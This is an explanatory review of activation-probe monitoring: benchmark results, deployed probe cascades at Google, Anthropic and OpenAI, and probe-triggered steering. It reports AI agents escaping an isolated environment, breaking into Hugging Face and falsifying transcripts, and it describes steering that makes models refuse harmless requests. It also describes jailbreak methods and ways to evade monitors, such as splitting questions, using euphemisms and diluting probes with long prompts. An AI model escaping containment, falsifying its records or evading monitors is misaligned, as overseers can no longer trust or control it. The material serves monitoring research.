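The first task was to recognise high-stakes messages in data from McKenzie and colleagues, and the second was to predict whether Llama-3.2-3B would refuse a request. The other two involved agents built on Qwen2.5-7B. In AgentDojo, a tool returns data containing hidden malicious instructions, and the probe had to predict whether the agent would carry them out. In ST-WebAgentBench, an agent uses customer-management software through a browser, and the probe had to predict whether the agent would fail its task.

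Gao fixed the thresholds before the test, aiming for false-positive rates of at most 5% and 10% with 95% confidence. The table shows the results for the main activation probe on each task.

| Task | Harmless examples for the threshold | AUROC | 5% limit: false positives | 5% limit: caught | 10% limit: false positives | 10% limit: caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes messages | 69 | 0.94 | 1.0% | 50.0% | 2.0% | 64.6% |
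| Refusals | 372 | 0.93 | 1.8% | 71.9% | 8.7% | 77.8% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 0.80 | 0% | 5.3% | 18.7% | 52.6% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | 0.87 | No threshold | – | No threshold | – |

On the first two tasks, the false-positive rates stayed within the limits, and the probes caught half to three-quarters of the cases. The high-stakes probe's false-positive rate was only a fifth of its limit. This may be partly because 69 examples are barely enough for a 5% limit, so the threshold had to be set at the highest harmless score.

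Some requests in the refusal test also appeared in the probe's training data. On the 762 requests that did not, the probe still caught 70.6% at the 5% limit, so the overlap does not explain the result.

Gao also compared the probes with monitors that used only the text. At the 5% limit, a monitor based on words caught 37.8% of high-stakes messages, and combining it with the probe raised this to 64.2%. A stronger text monitor, which included forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter language model, caught 61.3% of refusals, and combining it with the probe raised this to 71.9%.

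Probes have a practical advantage because some information is easier to extract from hidden states than from words. A model computes its hidden states from the text it has read, so these gains do not mean that hidden states contain extra information. An ideal monitor with all of that text could do at least as well as any probe.

Choosing a probe by its AUROC can also produce a worse alarm. In an exploratory test on refusals, Gao trained a monitor to do well at false-positive rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit it caught 81.1% of refusals instead of 77.8% and raised fewer false alarms. A similar attempt at the 5% limit lowered detection from 71.9% to 57.4%. Gao had seen the test results before trying this, so the improvement needs confirmation on new data.

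AgentDojo was the task where the false alarm rate exceeded the limit. Gao ran each case ten times and counted a false alarm if the monitor flagged any of the safe runs, and a detection if it flagged any of the unsafe ones. At the 5% limit, the probe raised no false alarms but caught only two of the 38 cases with an unsafe run. At the 10% limit, it caught 20 of them but raised false alarms in 14 of the 75 cases with a safe run, a rate of 18.7%. The text monitor and the combination both had false alarm rates of 20.0%.

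The threshold had been set correctly, using 100 independent cases, with an upper bound of 8.9% on the false-alarm rate. If the test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.17%, so Gao concludes that the two groups of cases differed. The test used different user tasks, as live monitoring would, and the guarantee did not hold for them.

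A second AgentDojo probe, which averaged the hidden states over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of the 38 cases at the 5% limit. The two figures are not directly comparable because the AUROC is for individual runs and the detection rate is for groups of ten. Still, an operator who saw only the AUROC would not expect the alarm to miss every case. This task required predicting what the model would do, and probes often fail at that even when they recognise a dangerous situation.

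Other AgentDojo figures depended on how Gao defined a case. When Gao counted only the first run of each case and reset the thresholds, the text monitor's detection rate at the 5% limit rose from 5% to 36%, although only 14 of these runs were unsafe. At the original 5% threshold, all the detections came from tasks involving Slack, a workplace messaging service, so an operator whose agent handles travel bookings could not assume even the low average detection rate. AgentDojo also had only 38 unsafe cases, below the minimum of 40 that Gao had set, so Gao treats its results as insufficient to support any monitor.

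On ST-WebAgentBench, Gao had only 23 independent harmless examples for setting the threshold, and would have needed at least six more to support a 10% limit or 36 more to support a 5% limit. The procedure therefore set no threshold, and the monitor abstained. A monitor that never raises an alarm has a false-positive rate of zero, and Gao warns against reporting this as a success. The 173 usable test runs produced 2,237 readings, but this number overstates the amount of independent data because many readings came from the same few task templates.

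## What have deployed probe monitors shown?

Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI have each described a monitor that begins with activation probes and passes some cases to a language model. Google and Anthropic have shown that this takes far less computation than having a language model check everything. It is still unknown how many harmful cases the probes catch in live use. The companies have not described any causal test of the features their probes read, so all three systems count as ordinary activation probing.

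### How a cascade saves computation

If the cheap first check in a cascade costs c₁ per request and passes on a fraction f of requests to a second check that costs c₂, the average cost per request is

c₁ + f × c₂

Before Anthropic used probes, it built a cascade from two language models. The first used about a third as much compute per request as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second model uses 1 unit of compute per request, the average is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, and the first model accounts for 77% of it. Most of the compute therefore went to screening requests that were never passed on. A linear probe uses almost no compute by comparison. If a probe does the first check and passes on 5.5% of traffic, the average falls to about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth of the earlier figure.

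The language model checks only the requests that the probe passes on, so operators set the probe's threshold low to avoid missing harmful ones. Anthropic's cascade sends every request that scores above a single threshold to the language model. In Google's cascade, the probe clears requests that score below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper one, and sends the rest to the language model to decide.

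### Gemini: a short attack in a very long prompt

Kramár and colleagues trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes use activations from only the user's input, at one layer near the middle of the model. A score above the threshold can trigger a "misuse mitigation" in place of an ordinary reply, but Kramár and colleagues do not specify what the mitigation should be. Harmful requests are hard to identify because defenders ask similar questions, such as how attackers carried out a well-known data breach.

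Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, and the first probes failed on prompts of that size. To test them, Kramár and colleagues surrounded short requests with code from public repositories. They placed the harmful requests at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. A linear probe that averages over all tokens missed 99% of these long attacks. An attention probe missed 88% of them but only 10% of short attacks.

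An attention probe can learn to give harmful tokens more weight, but a long enough prompt still outweighs them. Suppose a request has 100 harmful tokens, each with a weight of 1,000, and every other token has a weight of 1. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the harmful ones receive 99% of the total weight. In a prompt of a million tokens, they receive 9%. (Kramár and colleagues describe the attention probe's fault on long prompts as too many alarms, but their results show the opposite: it raised no false alarms on long harmless prompts and missed most of the attacks.)

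Training the attention probe on long prompts reduced the misses to 1.3%. But the hidden states of these prompts did not fit in the training chips' memory, and working around this made training 22 times as expensive. Kramár and colleagues therefore looked for designs that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

Their first design, MultiMax, replaces the average with a maximum:

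score = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ · yⱼ)

Here yⱼ is the hidden state of token j after a small neural network has transformed it, and each vₕ is a separate list of learned weights, called a head. Each head counts only its highest-scoring token, so harmless text cannot dilute the score. However, each additional token adds another chance of a misleadingly high score. If one harmless token in 100,000 triggered a false alarm, a prompt of 1,000 tokens would trigger one about 1% of the time, and a prompt of 900,000 tokens almost always would. One version of MultiMax flagged 44% of long harmless prompts.

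For further tests, Kramár and colleagues selected a compromise that takes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten neighbouring tokens and then uses the highest of these averages. This reduces the influence of a single odd token, and the length of the rest of the prompt doesn't matter. They also used AlphaEvolve, Google's automated system for improving programs, to search for new designs starting from the attention probe. One of the resulting designs did about as well as the selected probe.

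The table compares some of the probes with Gemini models prompted to classify the same requests. "Rewritten attacks" are requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro disguised as part of a story.

| Classifier | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 0.5% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
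| Attention probe | 0% | 87.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% | 2.38% |
| MultiMax applied to an attention probe | 44.0% | 0% | 0.8% | 3.9% | 21.93% |
| Selected probe, rolling windows | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| AlphaEvolve's probe | 1.7% | 4.8% | 11.3% | 27.6% | 2.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 2.04% |
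| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 13.4% | 10.6% | 33.9% | 2.21% |

The weighted error in the last column combines nine kinds of mistake. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a harmless question about security. These weights suit a service where attacks are rare, but they also mean that a probe can miss many attacks and have a low weighted error. The linear probe missed nearly every long attack, and its weighted error was about 6%.

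Kramár and colleagues write that their best probes are comparable to Flash and Pro at a small fraction of the cost. This fits their results better than their claim that one probe outperforms all the language models, because that probe's weighted error was 2.50%, higher than Flash's and Pro's.

Probe design mattered more than the random starting point used in training. Training each probe from 100 different random starting points and keeping the one that did best on validation data lowered the weighted error by 0.8 percentage points on average, compared with a typical run. Switching from the linear probe to the best design lowered it by almost four points.

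Kramár and colleagues tested a cascade that sent Flash the 8% of prompts for which the probe's score was least decisive, and its error was lower than that of the probe or Flash alone. Sending many more prompts to Flash raised the error again, so the probe must have been right about some prompts that Flash got wrong. A cascade could also have a lower error than Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

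The new designs did little against deliberate evasion. The selected probe missed 42% of the rewritten attacks and 26% of conversations that began innocently and became malicious over several turns. Flash missed 21% and 14%.

According to Kramár and colleagues, these findings informed the probes that Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini. The measurements come from test sets Google prepared, so they don't show how often the live probes raise an alarm or how many of those alarms are correct. The researchers also didn't alter Gemini's hidden states, so their comparisons are not a causal test.

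### Anthropic: a probe on every token of the exchange

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The system is meant to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It is named after its "constitution", a set of written rules that Anthropic uses to generate training examples.

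Anthropic's earlier system used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the reply, and attackers exploited the separation. Some split a harmful question into harmless-looking pieces of code and had Claude put them together. Others had Claude call dangerous chemicals by names such as "food flavorings", so that the reply looked innocent to a classifier that had not seen the prompt. The new system judges each reply together with its prompt, a pair that Cunningham and colleagues call an exchange.

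The first stage is a linear probe that reads the hidden states of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at every layer as the model writes. When the score passes a threshold, a second classifier, made from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, examines the exchange. The system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, so a strongly negative classifier score can outweigh a positive probe score. If the final score is above the limit, the system blocks the rest of the reply.

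A probe that scores a reply as it appears is hard to train because each label applies to the whole exchange. Suppose two replies begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to describe a weapon. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by averaging the scores over 16 tokens, then weighting the loss at each position by e^score. If three positions in a harmful exchange have scores of −2, −2 and 3, the last one gets about 99% of the weight, so the probe can treat the opening as harmless with almost no increase in loss. In a harmless exchange, the same rule puts most of the weight on the positions where the probe comes closest to a false alarm.

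An earlier version of the probe, on Claude Sonnet 4, let about 1.4% of attacks succeed in a test on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to break the safeguards. This nearly matched the Haiku classifier, but the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did. Using fewer layers made the probe worse. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked clearly better than using either alone. Combining two language-model classifiers helped less because their mistakes were more alike. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each combination using the test data, which may exaggerate the gains somewhat.

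They then ran the complete system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. This was a shadow deployment, meaning the system scored live requests but did not act on them. The probe sent about 5.5% of all requests to the second stage, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all requests. Cunningham and colleagues don't say how many of the refused requests were harmful. But even if all of them were harmless, the false-positive rate would be about 0.05%, far below the rates at which most research probes are tested.

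| Anthropic system | Computation, relative to the earlier system | Refusals on real traffic | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

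The headline fortyfold reduction in compute is relative to the single exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of any system in the table. Relative to the earlier system, the reduction is about 29-fold. Replacing two language models with a probe and one language model accounts for a factor of eight, and much of the rest came from a newer second-stage model and more efficient software.

The improvement in refusals also depends on which figures are compared. Cunningham and colleagues compare a refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Anthropic had published for its first system. In their table, the earlier system refused 0.073% of requests, and both intermediate systems refused fewer than the final one. The probe saved a great deal of computation without a large increase in refusals, but it did not reduce them.

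It is also unclear whether the probe made the system harder to break. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one serious vulnerability, meaning an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons. The rate of 0.005 per thousand attempts is the lowest in the table, but it is based on one event. If the final system were as vulnerable as the cascade of two language models, attackers would find an average of 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts and would have a 48% chance of finding one or none. Even at the earlier system's rate, that chance would be about 12%. These calculations treat the attempts as independent, but attackers refine their own ideas, so the real uncertainty is larger.

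No attacker in the final test found a universal jailbreak, one that draws detailed answers to all eight questions. The same was true of the cascade of two language models until experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and considerable effort. The final system could have similar weaknesses that its test did not reveal.

Anthropic designed and scored these tests, although many of the attackers were outsiders. Cunningham and colleagues varied the probe's layers and training loss, but these experiments are not causal tests either, because they changed only the probe and not Claude's hidden states.

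### OpenAI: probes as the first of four layers

Google's and Anthropic's systems monitor for harmful users. *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights of January 2026* points out that neither addresses models that misbehave on their own or learn during training to evade a probe. OpenAI's system targets misbehaving models.

OpenAI expanded it after an incident in July 2026, when AI agents taking part in an internal cybersecurity evaluation escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, sets out four layers of monitoring followed by a human response. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes what each layer does:

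- Layer 0 consists of activation probes, tuned to catch as much as possible at the price of false alarms.
- Layer 1 is a language model that reviews the agent's recent conversation, written reasoning and use of tools for signs of deception, unauthorised actions or attempts to manipulate an evaluation.
- Layer 2 is an investigating agent that reconstructs what happened and can run code in isolation to examine the evidence.
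- Layer 3 compares the agent's record with network logs and other outside evidence before deciding whether to alert a person. It covers only sensitive work, such as evaluations and training runs.

An alarm from a probe therefore triggers a review by another model, and people get involved only if the later layers classify the case as serious. The most urgent alerts usually reach OpenAI's staff within 15 minutes, and some can pause the agent's work automatically. For outside customers, the system can pause a conversation and let the user review it, but it does not routinely send flagged cases to OpenAI's staff.

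OpenAI also sends the reviewing model a random 5% of the traffic that the probes do not flag because, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), the company is still assessing whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. The sample is better suited to measuring misses than to preventing them, since a single missed case has only a 5% chance of being reviewed. If the probes repeatedly miss the same kind of case, the chance that at least one enters the sample passes 50% at 14 cases and 95% at 59. If reviewers found three real problems in the sample, OpenAI could estimate that the probes had missed about 60 in total, assuming the reviewing model recognised every problem in the sample.

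Not all traffic goes through the probes. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI sends two kinds straight to the reviewing model: training runs of its most advanced models with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and internal use of Codex, its coding agent. These are two of the settings where a misbehaving agent could do the most damage inside the company. NDTV Profit attributes the exceptions to "the sensitivity of the probes", which could mean that the probes miss too much for this work or raise too many alarms.

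This matters for the two successes that OpenAI reports. In the first, the company replayed the recorded behaviour from the Hugging Face incident with its new monitors running. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the point at which they breached Hugging Face in the original incident. The incident took place during an evaluation, which is not one of the two exempt categories, so the exemption doesn't rule out a contribution from the probes. But NDTV Profit does not report which layer raised the alert, and other evidence points towards the monitors that read text.

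Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes OpenAI's earlier report on the incident, in which the company claims that a different kind of monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running. That monitor was chain-of-thought monitoring, which reads the agents' written reasoning. Henry also quotes METR, which evaluates AI models and investigated the incident, as reporting that neither it nor OpenAI's researchers could still run the main model involved. A probe needs that model's hidden states, which a transcript does not contain. Unless OpenAI had saved the hidden states or regained access to the model, the replay could not have tested a probe on them. The replay is therefore no evidence that probes would have caught the attack.

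The other success came in a real incident in September, when a model in a training run found a way to reach the internet from an environment that was meant to be isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its most advanced models, which suggests that the run was the kind exempt from the probes. If the exemption already applied in September, a later layer of monitoring must have caught the escape.

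Neither case provides a detection rate or a false-positive rate for the probes, and NDTV Profit's description of them mentions no causal test. OpenAI has disclosed a design that does not rely entirely on the probes, since a twentieth of the traffic they don't flag is checked again.

### What outsiders have checked

The largest failure in July was in coverage. Diario TI reports that OpenAI had not switched on its misalignment monitors for the cybersecurity evaluations in which the attack began, so probe accuracy would have made no difference. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, states that the company now monitors its most advanced models in most settings, including all internal uses that involve tools.

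Outside investigators of the incident worked almost entirely from text. METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrusted AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. Henry searched METR's 91-page report and did not find the word "activation". METR found that the agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale, and could not rule out having missed more skilful attempts. These findings are a good reason to want a monitor that does not depend on what an agent writes, but they don't show that a probe would have worked.

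Goodfire calls the attack an unusually stark example of reward hacking, which its probes are trained to detect. Testing whether those probes would have flagged it would require training a version for the model involved and running that model over the transcripts again. METR's account suggests this was impossible.

People outside OpenAI have also tested its monitoring directly. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) found several new vulnerabilities in three weeks, but they examined the system as of 21 July, before the changes OpenAI described in October. Diario TI notes that OpenAI carried out the replay of the Hugging Face incident itself and that no independent validation has appeared.

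The evidence on Anthropic's system is somewhat stronger, because outsiders had a financial incentive to break it. According to the paper, the British and American governments' AI testing bodies and the research group FAR.AI also attacked various versions, but the results in its comparison of systems come from Anthropic's own programme. Google's figures come from tests its researchers built partly from internal data, so an outsider could not repeat them exactly.

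monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose that independent evaluators work inside a developer and test specific claims about its monitors. One claim is that the monitors cover every internal use of a model, and another is that they would detect an agent operating outside its developer's control. A first pilot with OpenAI has been announced.

Evaluators with this kind of access could measure what the probes contribute by staging the same simulated incidents twice, once with the probe layer in place and once with all traffic going straight to the reviewing model. They could then compare the number of incidents detected and the computation used. Incidents detected only without the probes would be the ones the probes had filtered out by mistake.

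## Can a probe correct a model while it runs?

A probe can trigger a correction while a model is writing. In published tests, such systems have reduced false claims and increased refusals of harmful requests, mostly on open models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. These systems use activation probes. Steering, which adds a direction to the model's hidden state, tests whether that direction causally affects the output, but the direction a system adds is often different from the one its probe reads.

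### The loop

A live correction repeats four steps for every token:

1. The model computes the token's hidden state h at the layer where the probe reads.
2. The probe scores h, and the software compares the score with a threshold θ.
3. If the score is above θ, the software replaces h with an altered state h′. Otherwise it leaves h alone.
4. The remaining layers compute from that state, the model writes the next token, and the loop starts again.

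The simplest alteration adds a fixed vector v, multiplied by a strength α:

h′ = h + αv

The conditional form adds the vector only when the probe fires:

h′ = h + g(h)αv, where g(h) = 1 if w · h + b > θ, and 0 otherwise

"The cats" gives a toy example with hidden state h = (2, 1), probe weights w = (0.6, 0.8) and bias b = 0, so the score w·h + b is 2.0. If the threshold θ is 1, the probe fires and αv is added to the state. With v = (−0.6, −0.8) and α = 3, the new state is (0.2, −1.4) and its score is −1.0. A state with a score of 0.9 would not change, because 0.9 is below the threshold.

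To affect the current token, the probe has to read at or before the layer that the software alters. If it reads at layer 30 and the change belongs at layer 15, the model has already computed layer 15, so the software can't make the change until the next token.

The gate g can take intermediate values. *GAPS* (2026) describes DSAS, a method that scales the change by a probe's output, so a weak signal causes a small change. The method in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) computes the gate once, at the last token of the prompt, and keeps it for the whole reply. This avoids flickering, but the gate cannot respond if the reply goes wrong halfway through.

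Activation capping, from *The Assistant Axis* (2026), makes the change depend on how far a state falls short. It uses a direction v associated with the model's default assistant character and raises any state that lies too low along it. For v of length 1,

h′ = h + max(0, τ − v · h)v

Capping barely changes a state just below the floor τ, but the floor still has to suit the text the model handles. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that floors set on English text for Qwen3-32B do not transfer to other languages. If ordinary replies in a language lie below the English floor, capping would alter them too.

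In response to an alarm, the software can alter the hidden state, make the model re-check what it has written, or stop the reply and refuse. Anthropic's cascade stops the reply and refuses when its combined score is too high.

### From constant to conditional steering

Li, Patel and colleagues at Harvard (2023) introduced an influential early method in *Inference-Time Intervention*. They used probes to choose where to steer, then steered at every token of the answer, whether or not a probe's score crossed a threshold. They steered attention heads, the parts of each layer that bring in information from other tokens. For each head in LLaMA-7B, they trained a linear probe to separate true from false answers in TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The best probe was 83.3% accurate. They then shifted the output of the 48 most accurate heads towards "true" by a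 fixed multiple of each head's usual variation.

On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, steering raised the main score from 32.5% to 65.1%. This score multiplies truthfulness by informativeness, because a model could be perfectly truthful by answering "I have no comment" every time. Stronger steering produced more of those answers. On the original LLaMA-7B, with only 5% of the questions available for training, steering raised the score from 30.5% to 43.5%, while putting a few worked examples in the prompt raised it to 49.5%. In a later test on Llama 2 7B, *IDEEA* (2026) found that the method increased truthfulness but turned 31% of all answers into refusals. Choosing the direction to suit each input reduced the refusals.

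*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) added a condition for when to steer the model. The method uses a condition vector c that represents harmful requests and a behaviour vector v that produces refusals. The score is the cosine similarity between the activation h and the part of h that lies along c. For h = (2, 1) and c = (0.6, 0.8), the score is 2.0 divided by the length of h, or 0.89. A search over the training prompts picks the layer, the threshold, and whether scores above or below the threshold meet the condition. Once the condition is met, the software adds v in every later forward pass.

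They tested the method on 450 harmful and 500 harmless requests. These are the refusal rates for three of the models:

| Model | Harmful, before | Harmful, after | Harmless, before | Harmless, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% | 90.7% | 0% | 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% | 86.2% | 5.2% | 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% | 83.3% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

Adding the refusal vector without the condition made the models refuse harmless requests as well. The harmless requests were everyday tasks, such as naming two countries that use the euro, and came from the same collection as the harmless training examples. A condition vector that partly reflected differences in style between the two collections would therefore also do well on this test. The experiment shows that the refusal vector affects refusals, but it gives no causal evidence about the condition vector, which is only used to read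 the model's activations.

### The best detector is not the best lever

Li and colleagues raised the score from 30.5% to 42.3% by steering along the difference between the average true and average false state. Using the probe's own weights as the steering vector raised it to only 34.8%.

The earlier example of a hidden state with two correlated numbers shows why the best direction for a probe can differ from the best direction for steering. Suppose true and false statements differ on average only in the first number, and within each group the variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.5. The best linear probe again has weights proportional to (2, −1). Used as a steering vector, (2, −1) also lowers the second number, which is unrelated to truth in this example, so less of the push goes to the first. The difference between the averages, (1, 0), moves only the first number.

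*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* tested the whole range between these two directions, using

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the difference between the averages and Σ the covariance within the groups. In the example, λ = 0 gives (2, −1), λ = 1 gives (4, −1), and a very large λ gives (1, 0). The study covered truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. It set the strength of each direction so that all of them disturbed the models' predictions on neutral sentences equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, steering worked best nearer to the difference between averages than probing did. For sentiment, a direction in between steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the plain difference, but this gain shrank or disappeared when the texts for probing and steering matched. The directions came from the formula, so the result may not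 hold exactly for probes trained step by step.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tests methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B using 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Each method has to detect a concept in a text and make the model include it in answers to ordinary instructions. A language model rates each steered answer from 0 to 2 on how well it includes the concept, on relevance to the instruction and on fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a fluent answer that leaves out the concept scores zero.

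| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The first three methods detect concepts about equally well, but their steering scores differ by a factor of more than five. None of them steers as well as a written instruction. The ranking of sparse autoencoders is disputed, and *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that they can outperform simple baselines.

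In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma-2-2B questions such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?", a country that does not exist. A linear probe separated real from invented names with an AUROC of 1.000. But when they steered along the difference between the two groups' average states, the model refused less often and invented more answers. Steering worked better along a detection direction built from the model's output weights and rotated 15 degrees towards one that promotes refusal words. On a harder test, this raised refusals of plausible-sounding inventions from 13% to 60%, with a false-positive rate of 1.8%, or one of the 55 real questions.

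A direction that detects a behavior can sometimes also control it. In Gemma, a single direction was used both to detect and to remove the formatting marks that the model puts around computer code. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) derived a direction from a probe for whether the next event in a story is social. At moderate strength, steering OLMo along it raised the share of social events by 17 percentage points, and steering the opposite way lowered it by 24. Because detection and control coincide only sometimes, a developer has to test each direction by its effect on the output.

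The probe's own score cannot replace that test. *RAPTOR* (2026) calculates the smallest α that moves the probe's probability to 0.9999 or 0.0001 and counts reaching that target as success. This keeps the change small, but in the toy example an operator could raise the probe's probability of "singular" to nearly 1 and the model would still write "run".

### Making the model check its own claim

A probe can also trigger a correction in the model's text. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire, 2026) describes a system that does this for false claims in long answers by Gemma-3-12B. One probe finds passages that make factual claims, and another estimates the probability that each claim is false. If the probability exceeds 0.7, the software opens a separate conversation and asks the model to maintain, retract or correct the claim. The model answers up to 32 times, the majority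 decides the action, and further probes choose the best wording. The software then inserts the result into the original answer, and the model continues from there.

The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train the model to write good corrections, with rewards from the last group of probes. The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Training accounted for 10 percentage points of the reduction and the corrections themselves for 13. The other 35 came from later text, because the model made fewer false claims once its answer contained corrections. With the same probes and inserted corrections but no training, the original model made about 31% fewer false claims.

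The answers contained about 7% fewer claims overall, so greater caution explains only a small part of the improvement. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, labelled the claims both for training the probes and for scoring the results, so its mistakes could make the system look better than it is.

When the probes flagged a claim, they were right 85% of the time, and they caught 56% of the false claims. Gemma corrected 22% of the false claims they caught, retracted 36% and mishandled 42%. It therefore corrected or retracted about a third of all false claims in the answers. The software changes the text, not the hidden states, so the result is not evidence that Gemma uses the features the probes read.

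### What else changes

Steering can damage a model's writing. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared steering with prompting on 50 behaviours. Steered replies scored 49.3 for coherence and 44.0 for relevance, while prompted replies scored about 88 and about 80. According to *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), weak steering has hardly any effect and strong steering produces nonsense or repetition. At strengths in between, the model sometimes returns to its original topic despite the steering. At the highest strength in the story experiment, 8 of 100 stories had disruptive repetition and 7 contained no events.

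Steering can change a model's replies in unwanted ways even when they stay fluent. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) steered three models towards one behaviour at a time and measured many others. Steering one behaviour significantly changed about 22 to 33 others on average. Random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007, so the side effects came from what the steering directions represented, not from disturbing the model in general. Selectivity measures such side effects, but the grammar experiments used only one control property and so could not show them on this scale.

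Steering a model toward refusal can also make it refuse more harmless requests. The steering methods in *Constitutional adapters* (2026) raised refusal rates on two collections of harmless requests by 10 to 18 percentage points. The models' performance on general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, but they did worse at coding and calling tools, which matters for agents. The right steering strength also differs between models. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), adding refusal directions to prompts the models normally accept increased refusals greatly in Llama models and less in Gemma models.

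A gate, which applies steering only when the probe fires, should limit this damage to those cases. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* tested the idea by steering models towards "I don't know" on 4,000 factual questions. Without a gate, steering made models say "I don't know" 18 to 44 points more often on questions where they rarely repeated their wrong answer when asked again, but only 2 to 5 points more often where they kept repeating it. Steering rarely turned a wrong answer into a right one. The gate had to keep at least 80% of the benefit on the rarely repeated errors and at least halve the loss of correct answers. It protected correct answers, but met both conditions only on Qwen.

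### The price of a false alarm

In the earlier example of a million sessions, a second check reduced 49,995 false alarms to about 500. If the alarm itself triggers a refusal or a steering vector, the user receives a different reply in all 49,995 of those harmless sessions.

A user who sees a refusal can rephrase or complain, but a steered reply may just be worse, with no sign of the reason. Re-checking is more tolerant of probe errors because the model can keep a claim that was right, although it may also retract it.

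If the probe can fire at any token, the chance of a false alarm also grows with the length of the reply. If the probe wrongly fires on one in a thousand harmless tokens, and these errors are independent, false alarms will alter 39% of harmless 500-token replies. Under Lee and colleagues' rule, the refusal vector then stays on for the rest of the reply.

Switching the vector off does not undo its effect, because later tokens still use the keys and values stored for the altered token. The alteration may also change the word the model writes, which then becomes part of the input. Khatri's rounding experiments showed how far even a tiny difference can spread. To fully undo a correction triggered by a false alarm, the server has to discard everything it stored from the altered token onwards and regenerate the text from there.

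The same persistence can help, as it did with Gemma's later claims. But in rare cases, Prasad and colleagues saw repeated or severe corrections make the rest of the answer break down.

Changing a model's internal states also affects the states that the probe reads next. *VERS* (2026) steers reasoning models towards shorter reasoning, which somewhat reduces their accuracy, and suspends the steering when a probe detects that a useful check may be starting. The probe fired at 12.1% of possible points during steering, compared with 10% on unsteered text. A threshold set on unsteered text may therefore give a different alarm rate during steering.

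*VERS* also includes a control that any gated system could use. It compares the probe's gate with one that suspends steering at random, with both leaving about 28% of the points unsteered. If the random gate protected accuracy equally well, the benefit would come from steering less often, not from the probe.
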